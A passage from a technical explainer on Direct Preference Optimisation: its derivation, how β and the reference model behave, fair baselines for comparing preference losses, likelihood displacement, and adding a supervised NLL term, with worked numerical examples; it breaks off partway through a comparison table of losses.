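# Comparing preference-learning methods fairly: Direct Preference Optimisation, added supervised losses, and the baselines a claim needs

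## Supervised fine-tuning, preference pairs and how DPO works

Direct Preference Optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on comparisons between answers. Each comparison consists of a prompt and two answers, one of which a person or another model preferred. Training raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the other. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), by Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, introduced the method as a simpler alternative to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which was used to train the first popular chatbots.

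Researchers have since proposed many replacements for DPO. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (2026) compares twenty versions of DPO, including the original. Papers that propose a new method usually include a table in which it scores higher than DPO. To read such a table critically, readers need to know something about what DPO computes and which of its settings change the result. The mathematics is fairly short and starts from the probability that a language model assigns to an answer.

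### The probability of an answer, and supervised fine-tuning

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it outputs a probability for every token that could come next. The probability of a whole answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each conditional on the prompt and on the tokens before it. Logarithms turn the product into a sum:

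$$\log \pi(y\mid x)=\sum_{t}\log \pi(y_t\mid x,\,y_{<t})$$

Here $\pi$ is the model, which the literature often calls the "policy", a term from reinforcement learning. An answer of three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.8 and 0.25 has probability 0.1, or a log-probability of about −2.3. A 200-token answer whose every token has probability 0.9 has a log-probability of about −21. So any answer of ordinary length has a tiny probability, and longer answers tend to have smaller ones. Some preference losses correct for this by dividing the log-probability by the number of tokens. Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* that DPO does not.

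A model fresh from pretraining continues text; it does not reliably answer. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, give the example of an early GPT model whose response to a request to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old was "Explain the theory of gravity to a 6 year old." Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is the usual first remedy. Developers collect prompts with good answers and continue training on them with the same next-token objective as before. For one example the loss is

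$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}=-\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)$$

where $\theta$ stands for the weights that training adjusts. This is the negative log-likelihood (NLL) of the answer, and lowering it means raising the answer's probability. In practice the sum runs over the answer's tokens only, because the prompt is something the user will supply. No Starch Press' *The Craft of Post-Training* (2026) translates the per-token average back into probabilities: a loss of 2.3 corresponds to a probability of about 0.1 on the correct token, and a loss of 1.8 to about 0.165.

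SFT raises the probability of one given answer and contains no example of what to avoid. According to Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, SFT updates the model token by token towards a specific text, whereas preference training works on whole responses and also gives negative feedback.

### Preference pairs and the Bradley-Terry model

The negative feedback comes from preference pairs. Jurafsky and Martin adapt an example from a public dialogue dataset. The prompt is a question about what malaria is. The chosen answer cites a public-health page and calls it a serious disease caused by a parasite, and the rejected answer is "I don't know what malaria is." Human annotators produce some pairs directly. Others come from rankings, since a ranking of $N$ answers yields $N(N-1)/2$ pairs, and a growing share comes from language models acting as annotators. A preference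 is often easier to collect than a demonstration, because an annotator can judge a result without knowing how to produce it.

Turning pairs into a training signal requires an assumption about how preferences arise. Nearly everyone uses the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It gives each answer a hidden score, or reward, $r(x,y)$, and makes the probability that answer $y_1$ wins depend on the difference:

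$$P(y_1 \succ y_2\mid x)=\sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

If two responses have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. A lead of 1 raises the higher-scoring response's chance to 73%, and a lead of 2 raises it to 88%. Adding the same constant to both scores changes nothing, and DPO depends on that property. In *Lecture 2* of his course on post-training, Lambert calls the model a useful approximation and "not a law of nature". That seems right, since it can't represent, for example, two groups of annotators who consistently want opposite things.

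### Maximising reward without drifting too far

In classic RLHF, developers first fit a separate network, the reward model, to the pairs by maximising the Bradley-Terry probability of the recorded choices. They then train the language model to produce answers that score well, subject to a penalty:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

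The reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the language model, normally taken straight after SFT. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the current model has moved from that copy. It is the average, over answers sampled from the current model, of the log of the ratio between each answer's probability under the current model and its probability under the reference. A larger β penalises this divergence more strongly.

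Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. First, a reward model is accurate only on answers similar to those it was fitted to, so a language model that moves far enough from them will produce bad answers that score well. Second, without the penalty, the language model can collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

Developers usually optimise this objective with reinforcement learning. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) samples answers from the current model, scores them with the reward model and limits how much each update can change the model. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) samples several answers to the same prompt and raises the probability of those that score above the group's average. Both methods repeatedly generate answers during training, which is slow.

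### From that objective to the DPO loss

DPO reaches the same objective without a separate reward model and without sampling during training. The derivation takes four steps.

Start with the best possible model for a given reward, ignoring for the moment how anyone would train it. Writing out the KL term, flipping the sign and dividing by β turns the objective into

$$\min_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi}\Big[\log\pi(y\mid x)-\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\Big]$$

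The bracket equals the log of $\pi$ divided by $\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{r/\beta}$. If that denominator were a proper probability distribution, the whole expression would be a KL divergence, which is zero when the two distributions match and positive otherwise. It does not sum to 1, so divide it by its sum over all answers, $Z(x)$. The division adds a term that $\pi$ cannot affect, and the minimum falls where the two distributions match:

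$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big)$$

The optimal policy reweights the reference model's probabilities, multiplying each by a factor that grows with reward. Suppose there are three possible answers, with reference probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and rewards 0, 1 and 2. With β = 5, the optimal probabilities hardly change, at about 0.54, 0.33 and 0.13. With β = 1, they are 0.28, 0.38 and 0.34. With β = 0.1, the third answer's probability exceeds 0.999.

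For real text this formula is useless as it stands. $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible answer, and with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens there are $10^{1000}$ strings of length 200. The second step is to solve for the reward instead. Taking logs and rearranging gives

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

An answer's reward is therefore β times the log of the ratio of its probability under the optimal model to its probability under the reference model, plus a term that depends only on the prompt.

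The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt. Substituting this expression for both rewards therefore cancels the term $\beta\log Z(x)$, which contains the intractable sum. Removing the term loses nothing of value, because two reward functions that differ only by a function of the prompt imply the same preferences and the same optimal model, as Rafailov and colleagues prove.

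What remains is an expression for the probability of a preference in which the only unknown is the model itself. The last step is to replace the optimal model with the one in training, $\pi_\theta$, and maximise the probability of the recorded choices. Write $h_\theta(y)$ for the log-ratio of an answer $y$, meaning its log-probability under $\pi_\theta$ minus its log-probability under $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. With $y_w$ for the chosen answer and $y_l$ for the rejected one, the loss is

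$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\Big(\beta\,\big(h_\theta(y_w)-h_\theta(y_l)\big)\Big)\Big]$$

This is ordinary logistic regression on the gap between two log-ratios. At the start of training the model equals the reference, both log-ratios are zero, and the loss on every pair is $\log 2$, about 0.69. Suppose that after some updates, with β = 0.1, the chosen answer's log-probability has risen by 5 and the rejected answer's has fallen by 5. The gap is 10, the term inside $\sigma$ is 1, and the loss is down to 0.31. (A fall of 5 for the chosen answer and 15 for the rejected one would give exactly the same loss, which the next section takes up.)

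The gradient of the loss raises $\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)$ and lowers $\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)$, and it gives each pair a larger weight the more wrongly the model currently orders it. In the example, the weight falls from 0.5 to 0.27 by the time the loss is 0.31, so a pair affects training less as the model learns to separate it. Rafailov and colleagues found this weighting important. They also tried unlikelihood training, which raises one probability and lowers the other without this weighting, and on summarisation it produced a model that repeated the word "when" for line after line.

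DPO corresponds exactly to RLHF at the optimum if the model can represent any distribution and the preferences follow Bradley-Terry. A real network trained for about an epoch on a finite set of pairs meets none of these conditions exactly. The derivation explains the form of the loss, but it doesn't show whether DPO will beat PPO or any other method on a given task.

### What β and the reference model do in practice

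The DPO loss has no separate KL penalty. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes the penalty as implicit in the use of the reference model. To see how this works, suppose the loss on a pair becomes negligible once the term inside $\sigma$ reaches 5. That takes a gap of 10 between the two log-ratios when β = 0.5 and a gap of 50 when β = 0.1, so with the smaller β the model has to move much further before the pair stops affecting it. A large β therefore keeps the model near the reference, and a small one lets it move further away, at the risk of over-optimising.

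In practice, PPO and DPO control divergence from the reference model differently. Lambert notes in *Lecture 6* that reinforcement learning applies its KL penalty to fresh samples throughout training, and that some runs adjust the penalty's strength as they go. In DPO, the dataset and β fix the target before training starts. Measuring the KL divergence during DPO training is optional, and two methods that both use β = 0.1 can end up at quite different distances from the reference.

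Rafailov and colleagues used β = 0.1 by default and 0.5 for summarisation, and tried values from 0.05 to 5 in a small sentiment experiment. These values are starting points, and a recurring problem in this literature is that researchers copy the default without searching for a better value.

DPO's derivation assumes that the answers in each pair came from the reference model, but public datasets usually contain answers from other models. Where no suitable SFT model existed, Rafailov and colleagues made one by fine-tuning on the chosen answers, which brings the reference closer to the data. So a "DPO" result may or may not include supervised training on the chosen answers. Some later losses, including SimPO and ORPO, use no reference model.

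### Offline and online training

DPO as described is offline: the pairs exist before training starts and stay fixed. PPO and GRPO are online, because the model generates new answers as it trains and learns from their scores. Offline training is cheaper, more stable and easier to repeat, which makes it attractive for controlled comparisons. Its weakness is coverage. If no pair in the dataset contains the kind of mistake a model has come to make, no gradient corrects it. (Between the two lie recipes that collect some answers from the model under training and then run DPO on the fixed result.)

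Lambert judges that DPO produces a good model but usually not the best one, since laboratories with enough engineers can get better results with other methods. DPO is still in use, and he lists Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3, two open models from 2025, as trained with it after SFT. Gorbatovski and colleagues compared methods entirely offline and warn that their conclusions do not automatically carry over to online training. The same caution applies to any result on fixed pairs.

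### The datasets and benchmarks that keep recurring

A handful of names appear in almost every comparison. UltraFeedback and Reddit TL;DR supply training pairs, and the other four serve as tests.

| Name | What it contains | What researchers measure with it |
|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | Varied prompts (instructions, code, creative writing, mathematics, general knowledge) with answers from several models and GPT-4's ratings of them | Usually nothing directly; it provides preference pairs |
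| Reddit TL;DR | Forum posts with summaries, plus human preferences between pairs of summaries | How often a judge prefers the model's summary to a human-written one |
| GSM8K | Grade-school mathematics word problems, 1,319 of them in the test set | Share of final answers that match the correct one |
| MATH | Competition mathematics problems, 5,000 in the test set | Share of final answers that match the correct one |
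| AlpacaEval 2 | 805 general instructions | How often a GPT-4 judge prefers the model's answer to a fixed GPT-4 answer; the "length-controlled" version corrects for the judge's taste for long answers |
| Arena-Hard | 500 difficult requests from users of a public chatbot site | Win rate against a fixed GPT-4 answer, again with a GPT-4-class judge |

A program can check the answers to the mathematics tests. A language model judges the outputs for AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, and for TL;DR in most recent work, and the wording of its prompt affects the results. Rafailov and colleagues compared a plain prompt with one that also asked for conciseness. GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries to PPO's 47% of the time with the plain prompt and 54% with the other. Human judges preferred DPO's summaries 58% of the time.

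### How papers claim to beat DPO

DPO itself was introduced with a claim of this type, against PPO. On Reddit TL;DR, Rafailov and colleagues reported a win rate of about 61% against human-written summaries, compared with 57% for PPO. By 2024, DPO had become the method that new losses were expected to beat. Researchers now usually run SFT on an open model, train copies of it on UltraFeedback with DPO, some published rivals and the new loss, and report scores on AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard. Gorbatovski and colleagues cite the 2024 papers that introduced SimPO, Cal-DPO and ASFT as examples of work whose claims to the "best" method depend on neglected details of the set-up.

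They then retrained these methods, giving each one the same search over at least six values of β and four learning rates. With Llama 3.1 8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, SimPO scored 21.5 on Arena-Hard and DPO scored 19.0, but the uncertainty on each score is about 1.9 points either way, so the intervals overlap. Cal-DPO and ASFT scored lower than DPO, at 15.2 and 13.5. On Reddit TL;DR, with a 3-billion-parameter model, SimPO won 91.6% of 500 comparisons and DPO won 91.2%, a difference of two posts.

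A table in which a new method leads can mislead in three ways: through missing baselines, unequal treatment and narrow testing.

If a new loss changes several things at once, the results table needs a row for each change. When a method combines a preference term with an NLL term on the chosen answers, its lead over plain DPO may come entirely from the NLL term, and only a run of DPO with the same term can rule this out. The 2023 paper included a good baseline for summarisation, a model fine-tuned on the chosen summaries alone. This model barely improved on the SFT model, so exposure to good summaries does not explain DPO's result. For dialogue, the public PPO model that Rafailov and colleagues tried never did better than Pythia-2.8B, the pretrained model from which they had built their DPO model, so they used the best of 128 sampled answers as a rough proxy for PPO. This was a reasonable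 substitute, but it leaves the dialogue comparison with PPO untested.

Methods are treated unequally when one gets more data, a better starting model or a longer search for good settings. Rafailov and colleagues said they had not meaningfully tuned β on summarisation. Since DPO was their own method, this could only weaken their case. But if a later paper uses DPO as a baseline without tuning β, the new method looks better than it should. Tuning β can have a large effect. When Gorbatovski and colleagues added a tunable β to ASFT, which originally had none, its length-controlled score on AlpacaEval 2 rose by 8.27 points.

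One dataset at one model size is too narrow a test to support a general claim. Reddit TL;DR with a recent model is close to useless for ranking methods, because seven of the eight that Gorbatovski and colleagues tried won more than 90% of the time. When they trained models on UltraFeedback, the methods showed no clear order at 3 billion parameters but separated into a stronger and a weaker group at 8 billion. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* reports a stronger effect, which its subtitle calls "scale-dependent ranking inversions": the method that leads at one model size can trail at another.

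## How DPO can succeed while the preferred answer becomes less likely

For each pair, the DPO loss depends only on the gap between the chosen answer's log-ratio and the rejected answer's. Training can widen this gap by raising the chosen answer's probability, or by lowering both probabilities, as long as the rejected one falls faster. A run can reach a low loss while the model becomes less likely to give the answers that annotators preferred. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call this likelihood displacement. It is common; *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) cites eleven papers that report it.

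### Two outcomes with the same loss

Suppose β = 0.1, and the reference model gives the chosen answer a log-probability of −40 and the rejected answer −42. Training might end in either of these ways:

| | Chosen log-probability | Rejected log-probability | Chosen log-ratio | Rejected log-ratio | Gap | β × gap | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | −40 | −42 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.693 |
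| Outcome A | −50 | −70 | −10 | −28 | 18 | 1.8 | 0.153 |
| Outcome B | −36 | −56 | +4 | −14 | 18 | 1.8 | 0.153 |

Both runs finish with a margin (β times the gap) of 1.8 and a loss of about 0.153, but the chosen answer becomes about 55 times more likely in outcome B and about 22,000 times less likely in outcome A ($e^{10}\approx 22{,}026$).

It is tempting to think that the reference model rules out outcome A. Rearranging the gap shows why it doesn't:

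$$\big[\log\pi_\theta(y_w)-\log\pi_\theta(y_l)\big]-\big[\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l)\big]$$

The second bracket is a constant, known before training starts. The first stays the same if both log-probabilities rise or fall by the same amount, so the chosen answer can become less likely without increasing the loss. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) considers the limiting case in which the rejected answer's probability goes to zero. The loss then also goes to zero, whatever non-zero probability the chosen answer has. Because the loss uses log-probabilities, a small drop in the rejected answer's probability can also widen the gap as much as a large rise in the chosen answer's. For example, cutting the rejected answer from 0.02 to 0.01 has exactly the same effect as raising the chosen one from 0.4 to 0.8.

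### What one training step does

The gradient of the DPO loss on one pair is $-\beta s\,(g_w-g_l)$, where $g_w$ and $g_l$ are the gradients of the log-probabilities of the preferred and rejected answers with respect to the model's weights. The factor $s=\sigma(-\beta\times\text{gap})$ shrinks as the model learns to separate the pair, and is 0.14 in both outcomes above.

If the two log-probabilities were separate dials, each step would turn one up and the other down by the same amount, and displacement could not happen. But they depend on the same weights. To first order, a step with learning rate η has these effects:

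$$\Delta\log\pi_\theta(y_w)\approx\eta\beta s\,\big(\|g_w\|^2-g_w\!\cdot g_l\big),\qquad \Delta\,\text{gap}\approx\eta\beta s\,\|g_w-g_l\|^2$$

The change in the gap is a square, so it is never negative. Training directly on the chosen answer raises its log-probability by $\|g_w\|^2$, while pushing the rejected answer down lowers it by $g_w\cdot g_l$. When the second term is larger, the chosen answer becomes less likely even though the step improves the loss.

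Similar answers tend to have similar gradients, so when the chosen and rejected answers are alike, pushing down the rejected one also pushes down the chosen one more strongly. SFT on the chosen answers weakens the upward push on them, because an answer that the model already fits has a small gradient. Consistent with this, *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* (Ren and Sutherland, 2024) reports that the later decline under DPO is worse after a longer SFT stage.

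### Pairs that are too similar

Pal, Karkhanis and colleagues (2024), in *Smaug*, studied pairs that differ in only a few tokens. Such pairs are common in mathematics, where a wrong solution may match a right one except for a digit. Suppose the chosen and rejected texts are identical except that the chosen one contains "7 × 8 = 56" and the rejected one "7 × 8 = 54". The tokens before the differing digit have the same probabilities in both texts, so their contributions cancel and they receive no training signal. DPO pushes the score of each token after the digit up in the chosen text and down in the rejected one, in proportion to one minus the token's current probability. If the model gives the next word a probability of 0.9 after the right number and 0.7 after the wrong one, the downward push is three times as strong as the upward one (0.3 against 0.1). The network processes the two contexts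 almost identically, so the word is likely to lose probability in both.

Razin and colleagues accept that a small edit distance (few changed tokens) can cause displacement in controlled settings like these, but found that it predicts little on ordinary preference data. They propose a measure based on hidden embeddings, the vectors that the network computes from the text so far before it scores the next token. With $H_w$ and $H_l$ for the sums of these vectors over the chosen and the rejected answer, their centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score is

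$$\text{CHES}=H_w\cdot H_l-\|H_w\|^2$$

This score also measures drag minus lift, but uses embeddings in place of gradients. To test it, the researchers ranked UltraFeedback pairs by score, took 512 pairs at each of five points in the ranking, and ran DPO separately on each subset. The chosen answers lost more probability in higher-scoring subsets and gained probability in the lowest-scoring one. When the researchers ranked the pairs by edit distance instead, the chosen answers gained probability in almost every subset. In high-scoring pairs, the rejected answer was often longer than the chosen one, so length differences in a dataset can also affect displacement.

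The same team's safety experiment shows that DPO on similar pairs can make a model refuse fewer unsafe requests, even when the training is meant to encourage refusal. The team sampled two answers per prompt from each of two chat models, Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already refused most unsafe requests. The prompts came from SORRY-Bench, a set of 450 unsafe requests. A judge model labelled the answers, and refusals counted as preferred. For over 70% of the prompts, both answers were refusals, so a separate reward model picked the preferred one. After one epoch of DPO, the refusal rate on the training prompts had dropped from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama, with similar drops on test prompts.

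The control condition, which paired human-labelled refusals with human-labelled compliant answers, supports the explanation. The chosen answers became more likely and refusals did not decline. But the team had used the largest learning rate at which training stayed stable, which was five times higher for the original pairs than for the control pairs, so part of the contrast may come from the learning rate. A cleaner comparison kept the higher rate but trained on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores, fewer than twenty pairs, and refusal rates rose. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) still uses the lost refusals as its example of displacement and gives similarity within pairs as the likely cause.

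### Where the lost probability goes

Probabilities sum to one, so other answers must gain probability. In outcome A the chosen answer started with a probability of about $4\times10^{-18}$, so its fall alone frees almost none. The shift is easier to see token by token. If the answer has 40 tokens, the typical token's probability falls from about 0.37 to 0.29. Other tokens gain the difference at every position, so a sampled answer becomes more likely to branch off into some other text.

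Razin and colleagues showed where the lost probability goes by training models to give one-token answers to a single prompt, which asks whether the model would say a given statement. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03 at its lowest, but the tokens that gained were mostly "yes" in lower case and "Yes" with a leading space, which is harmless. When they trained OLMo-1B, a smaller open model, to prefer "No" to "Never", "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01, and after five steps "Yes" had gained 0.40. By step 25 nearly all the probability had moved to "no" with a leading space, so the reversal of meaning was temporary in this case. They argue that the update follows the difference between the two tokens' vectors. Much of what "No" and "Never" have in common cancels in that difference, and what remains can point towards "Yes".

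Ren and Sutherland describe a more general tendency, the squeezing effect. It comes from the softmax, the function that converts a network's raw token scores (logits) into probabilities. *Beyond the Sampled Token* (2025) shows that a gradient step that lowers one token's log-probability lowers its logit and raises every other token's logit in proportion to that token's current probability. The most likely token therefore gains the most. Suppose four tokens have probabilities 0.70, 0.20, 0.09 and 0.01, and a step of size 1 pushes down the last. The new probabilities are about 0.80, 0.14, 0.06 and 0.002. The leading token gains 0.10, nearly all of it from the two middle tokens, because the rejected token started at only 0.01. The effect is worse when the rejected token starts out less likely, which matters for DPO on fixed datasets because other models wrote many of the answers.

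Ren and Sutherland looked for squeezing in real training by running SFT and then DPO on 5,000 pairs from UltraFeedback and from Anthropic-HH, a set of human preferences between dialogue answers. They used Pythia and Qwen1.5 models of up to 2.8 billion parameters. For 500 of the prompts, they also tracked answers outside the training data, including paraphrases of the chosen and rejected answers and random sentences. Every answer they tracked became less likely under DPO, but the paraphrases of rejected answers fell in probability faster than those of chosen answers, so the model was learning the preference. They then measured the token the model gave the highest probability at each position of the chosen answer. The summed log-probability of these tokens rose from −113 to −63 over eight epochs, faster than that of the chosen answers had risen during SFT. A distribution this peaked can make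 a model repeat stock phrases.

The theory also suggested a counterintuitive remedy, which is to include the rejected answers in the SFT stage so that DPO no longer pushes down answers that are already improbable. In comparisons judged by ChatGPT, the resulting model beat the one trained the usual way 47% of the time before DPO and 69% after four epochs of DPO. With Claude as the judge, it won 47% and 60%. The altered SFT stage also used twice as many answers, but this probably does not explain the gain, because the extra data had not helped before DPO began.

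Squeezing cannot be the whole cause of displacement, though. In the four-token example, add the upward push on a chosen token. That push lowers each other token's logit in proportion to its probability, which exactly cancels the squeeze. What remains is one step up for the chosen logit and one step down for the rejected logit, and the chosen token's probability must rise. Razin and colleagues prove this for any model with one-token answers and fixed hidden embeddings, the setting in which Ren and Sutherland did their analysis. Displacement needs something more, such as embeddings that move during training. (Whole answers also break the cancellation, since after the first difference the two pushes act in different contexts.)

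Later work confirms the effect in isolation but narrows its role in full DPO runs. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) reproduces squeezing in a softmax classifier without a language model. In *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) separated the two halves of the DPO gradient, the upward push on chosen answers and the downward push on rejected ones. At checkpoints throughout training, they checked whether each half moved the model towards the answers it gave at the end. With Pythia-2.8B trained on UltraFeedback, most of this movement came from the upward push when prompts were of the same kind as the training data, and the downward push had no consistent effect in either direction. For helpfulness prompts from another dataset, the downward push moved the model away from its final answers early in training and towards them later. If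 that holds more widely, squeezing describes single updates well but predicts the outcome of a full run poorly.

### When a fall is harmless

Some fall in the chosen answers is to be expected even when DPO works. *From r to Q* (2024), a follow-up by two of DPO's inventors and others, starts from the common practice of making the reference model by SFT on the chosen answers. If the reference model has learned their distribution exactly, the average log-ratio of a chosen answer is

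$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\Big[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\Big]=-\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta\big)\le 0$$

Any change to the model then lowers the average, even one that improves the model. No real SFT stage fits that well, and Razin and colleagues also saw displacement in models without prior SFT, so this explains only some of the observed falls.

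A small example shows how a model can improve while its chosen answers become less likely on average. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (Pan, Cai and colleagues, 2025) derives the distribution that minimises the DPO loss when chosen and rejected answers are independent of each other. An answer's probability under this distribution is proportional to its reference probability multiplied by (frequency among chosen answers / frequency among rejected answers)^(1/β). Suppose three kinds of answer make up 50%, 40% and 10% of the chosen answers and 40%, 10% and 50% of the rejected ones, the reference model matches the chosen answers, and β = 1. The optimal model then produces the three kinds 28%, 71% and 1% of the time. The most common kind of chosen answer loses almost half its probability, as it should, because annotators rejected it nearly as often as they chose it. The average log-probability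 of the chosen answers falls by 0.30, even though the model's answers are better.

Pan and colleagues also show, in an idealised setting, that an answer gains probability only while the win rate implied by the model's log-ratios is below the answer's actual win rate. A chosen answer that wins 70% of its comparisons will lose probability if the log-ratios imply a 90% win rate. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) proves a similar result and connects it to displacement.

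Experiments also show that a high chosen probability is a poor target in itself. *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) tracked win rates and the probabilities of the better answers, and found that raising those probabilities did not consistently improve the model. Widening the gap between the probabilities of the better and worse answers could also hurt performance, especially after 1,000 steps of DPO or of IPO, a variant with a squared loss. A low DPO loss is an unreliable target too. *Preference learning made easy* (2025) constructs two models where the one with the lower DPO loss has a worse win rate and diverges further from the starting model.

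Whether a drop in the preferred answer's probability does harm therefore depends on the task and the preference pairs. Open-ended requests have many good answers, so probability lost by one can easily move to another. DPO's record of improving general instruction-following suggests that this is what usually happens, as Razin and colleagues acknowledge. In mathematics, few answers are correct, so almost any probability lost by a correct solution goes to a wrong one. Several papers, including *Smaug*, found that DPO lowered scores on mathematics and reasoning tests. Safety training is vulnerable for a different reason. When both answers in a pair are refusals, the loss includes no comparison between refusing and complying, and nothing in the data prevents probability from moving to compliance.

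### What to log during training

At minimum, a DPO experiment should report the average log-probability of the chosen answers and of the rejected answers as two separate curves, on both the training pairs and a fixed set of held-out pairs. Much training code instead reports implicit rewards, which are β times the log-ratio between the trained model's probability and the reference model's. These also work, but they need to be divided by β before comparing runs with different β. At β = 0.1, for example, an average chosen reward of −1 means that the average log-probability of the chosen answers is 10 nats lower than under the reference model.

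The curves need regular measurements throughout training because their direction can change. In *3D-Properties* (2024), the chosen answers became more likely early in DPO training and less likely later, while answers outside the data became more likely. *ACPO* (2026), which trains models on images and text, reports that the chosen reward rose at first and fell markedly after step 1,000. A plot of the margin alone would not show either reversal.

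An average can also hide a minority of pairs whose chosen answer becomes much less likely, so the share of pairs whose chosen answer has fallen below its reference probability is worth recording. Ren and Sutherland's measurement of the model's most probable tokens is easy to add and shows whether the distribution is becoming too peaked. Judging whether the new answers are any good, which none of these curves measure, requires sampling answers at several checkpoints and scoring them on the task, with separate counts for behaviours such as refusal. If the chosen answers become less likely but the task scores don't drop, the run doesn't need fixing. If the scores drop too, the pairs with near-identical answers should be inspected first, and a loss that directly counters the fall in probability, such as DPO-Positive or DPO with an NLL term, becomes worth trying.

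## Adding a supervised term to a preference loss

If DPO makes the chosen answer less likely, an obvious remedy is to keep training the model to produce it. Supervised training on chosen answers can happen before preference training or during it. SFT-then-DPO completes the supervised stage first, then trains with the plain DPO loss. DPO+SFT adds the NLL of the chosen answer to the DPO loss, so every update includes supervised training. Most DPO+SFT runs do both, starting from an SFT model that also serves as the reference.

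Running SFT before DPO doesn't replace adding a supervised term to the loss. *From r to Q* reports that after SFT on the chosen answers, the implicit rewards of both chosen and rejected answers declined during DPO. Without the SFT stage, the chosen answers' implicit rewards stayed above zero.

### The combined loss and its weight

Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, used the following loss, where $n_w$ is the number of tokens in the chosen answer and α is the weight of the supervised term:

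$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO+SFT}}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}-\frac{\alpha}{n_w}\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)$$

Dividing by $n_w$ makes the NLL an average per token. Outcomes A and B above had the same DPO loss of 0.153, although the chosen answer's log-probability ended at −50 in A and −36 in B. If each answer has 20 tokens and α = 1, the added term is 2.5 in A and 1.8 in B. The totals are about 2.65 and 1.95, so B now has the lower loss. But A's total is still slightly below the 2.69 of the reference model, where training starts, so at this weight the term penalises displacement without ruling it out.

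The gradient shows how the balance changes during training. As before, let $g_w$ and $g_l$ be the gradients of the two log-probabilities, and let $s$ be the weight that DPO gives the pair, which starts at 0.5 and shrinks as the model separates the answers. The combined loss pushes the chosen answer up with strength $\beta s+\alpha/n_w$ and the rejected one down with strength $\beta s$. To first order, the chosen answer becomes more likely whenever

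$$g_w\cdot g_l<\Big(1+\frac{\alpha}{n_w\,\beta s}\Big)\|g_w\|^2$$

With β = 0.1, α = 1 and 20 tokens, the bracket equals 2 at the start of training, so the chosen answer's probability can withstand twice as much downward pull from the rejected answer as under plain DPO. When $s$ has fallen to 0.14, the bracket is about 4.5.

The supervised term's push stays constant while DPO's fades. *3D-Properties* counts this as an advantage, because the chosen answer can keep improving after the rejected answer's probability has approached zero. *Rethinking DPO* treats it as a danger, because the NLL term increasingly dominates the updates and raises the risk of overfitting. The two papers agree about the gradient, and which is right in practice depends mostly on how good the chosen answers are.

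Whether the NLL is averaged or summed over tokens matters more than most changes to α. For a 200-token answer with α = 1, an averaged NLL adds 0.005 to an initial DPO push of 0.05, while a summed NLL adds 1, twenty times DPO's push. Papers don't always make clear which they used. *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization* (2026) writes the supervised term without dividing by length, but reports that a weight of 0.5 made it about as large as the DPO loss at the start of training. The DPO loss starts at 0.693, so the NLL must have been about 1.4. That is plausible as an average per token (equivalent to a probability of 0.25) but far too small for a sum over an ordinary answer. Someone who copied the formula and weight literally would probably train a very different model.

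### Related losses, with and without a reference model

Several published losses combine the same ingredients differently. In the table, $\ell_w$ and $\ell_l$ are the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected answers under the model being trained, $h_w$ and $h_l$ are their log-ratios to the reference model, and $n_w$ and $n_l$ are their lengths in tokens. The last two columns give each loss for outcomes A and B with 20-token answers.

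| Method | Reference model | Loss on one pair | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Yes | $-\log\sigma\big(\beta(h_w-h_l)\big)$ | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| DPO+SFT | Yes | $-\log\sigma\big(\beta(h_w-h_l)\big)-\alpha\,\ell_w/n_w$ | 2.65 | 1.95 |
| DPO-Positive | Yes | $-\log\sigma\big(\beta(h_w-h_l-\lambda\max(0,-h_w))\big)$ | 3.24 | 0.15 |
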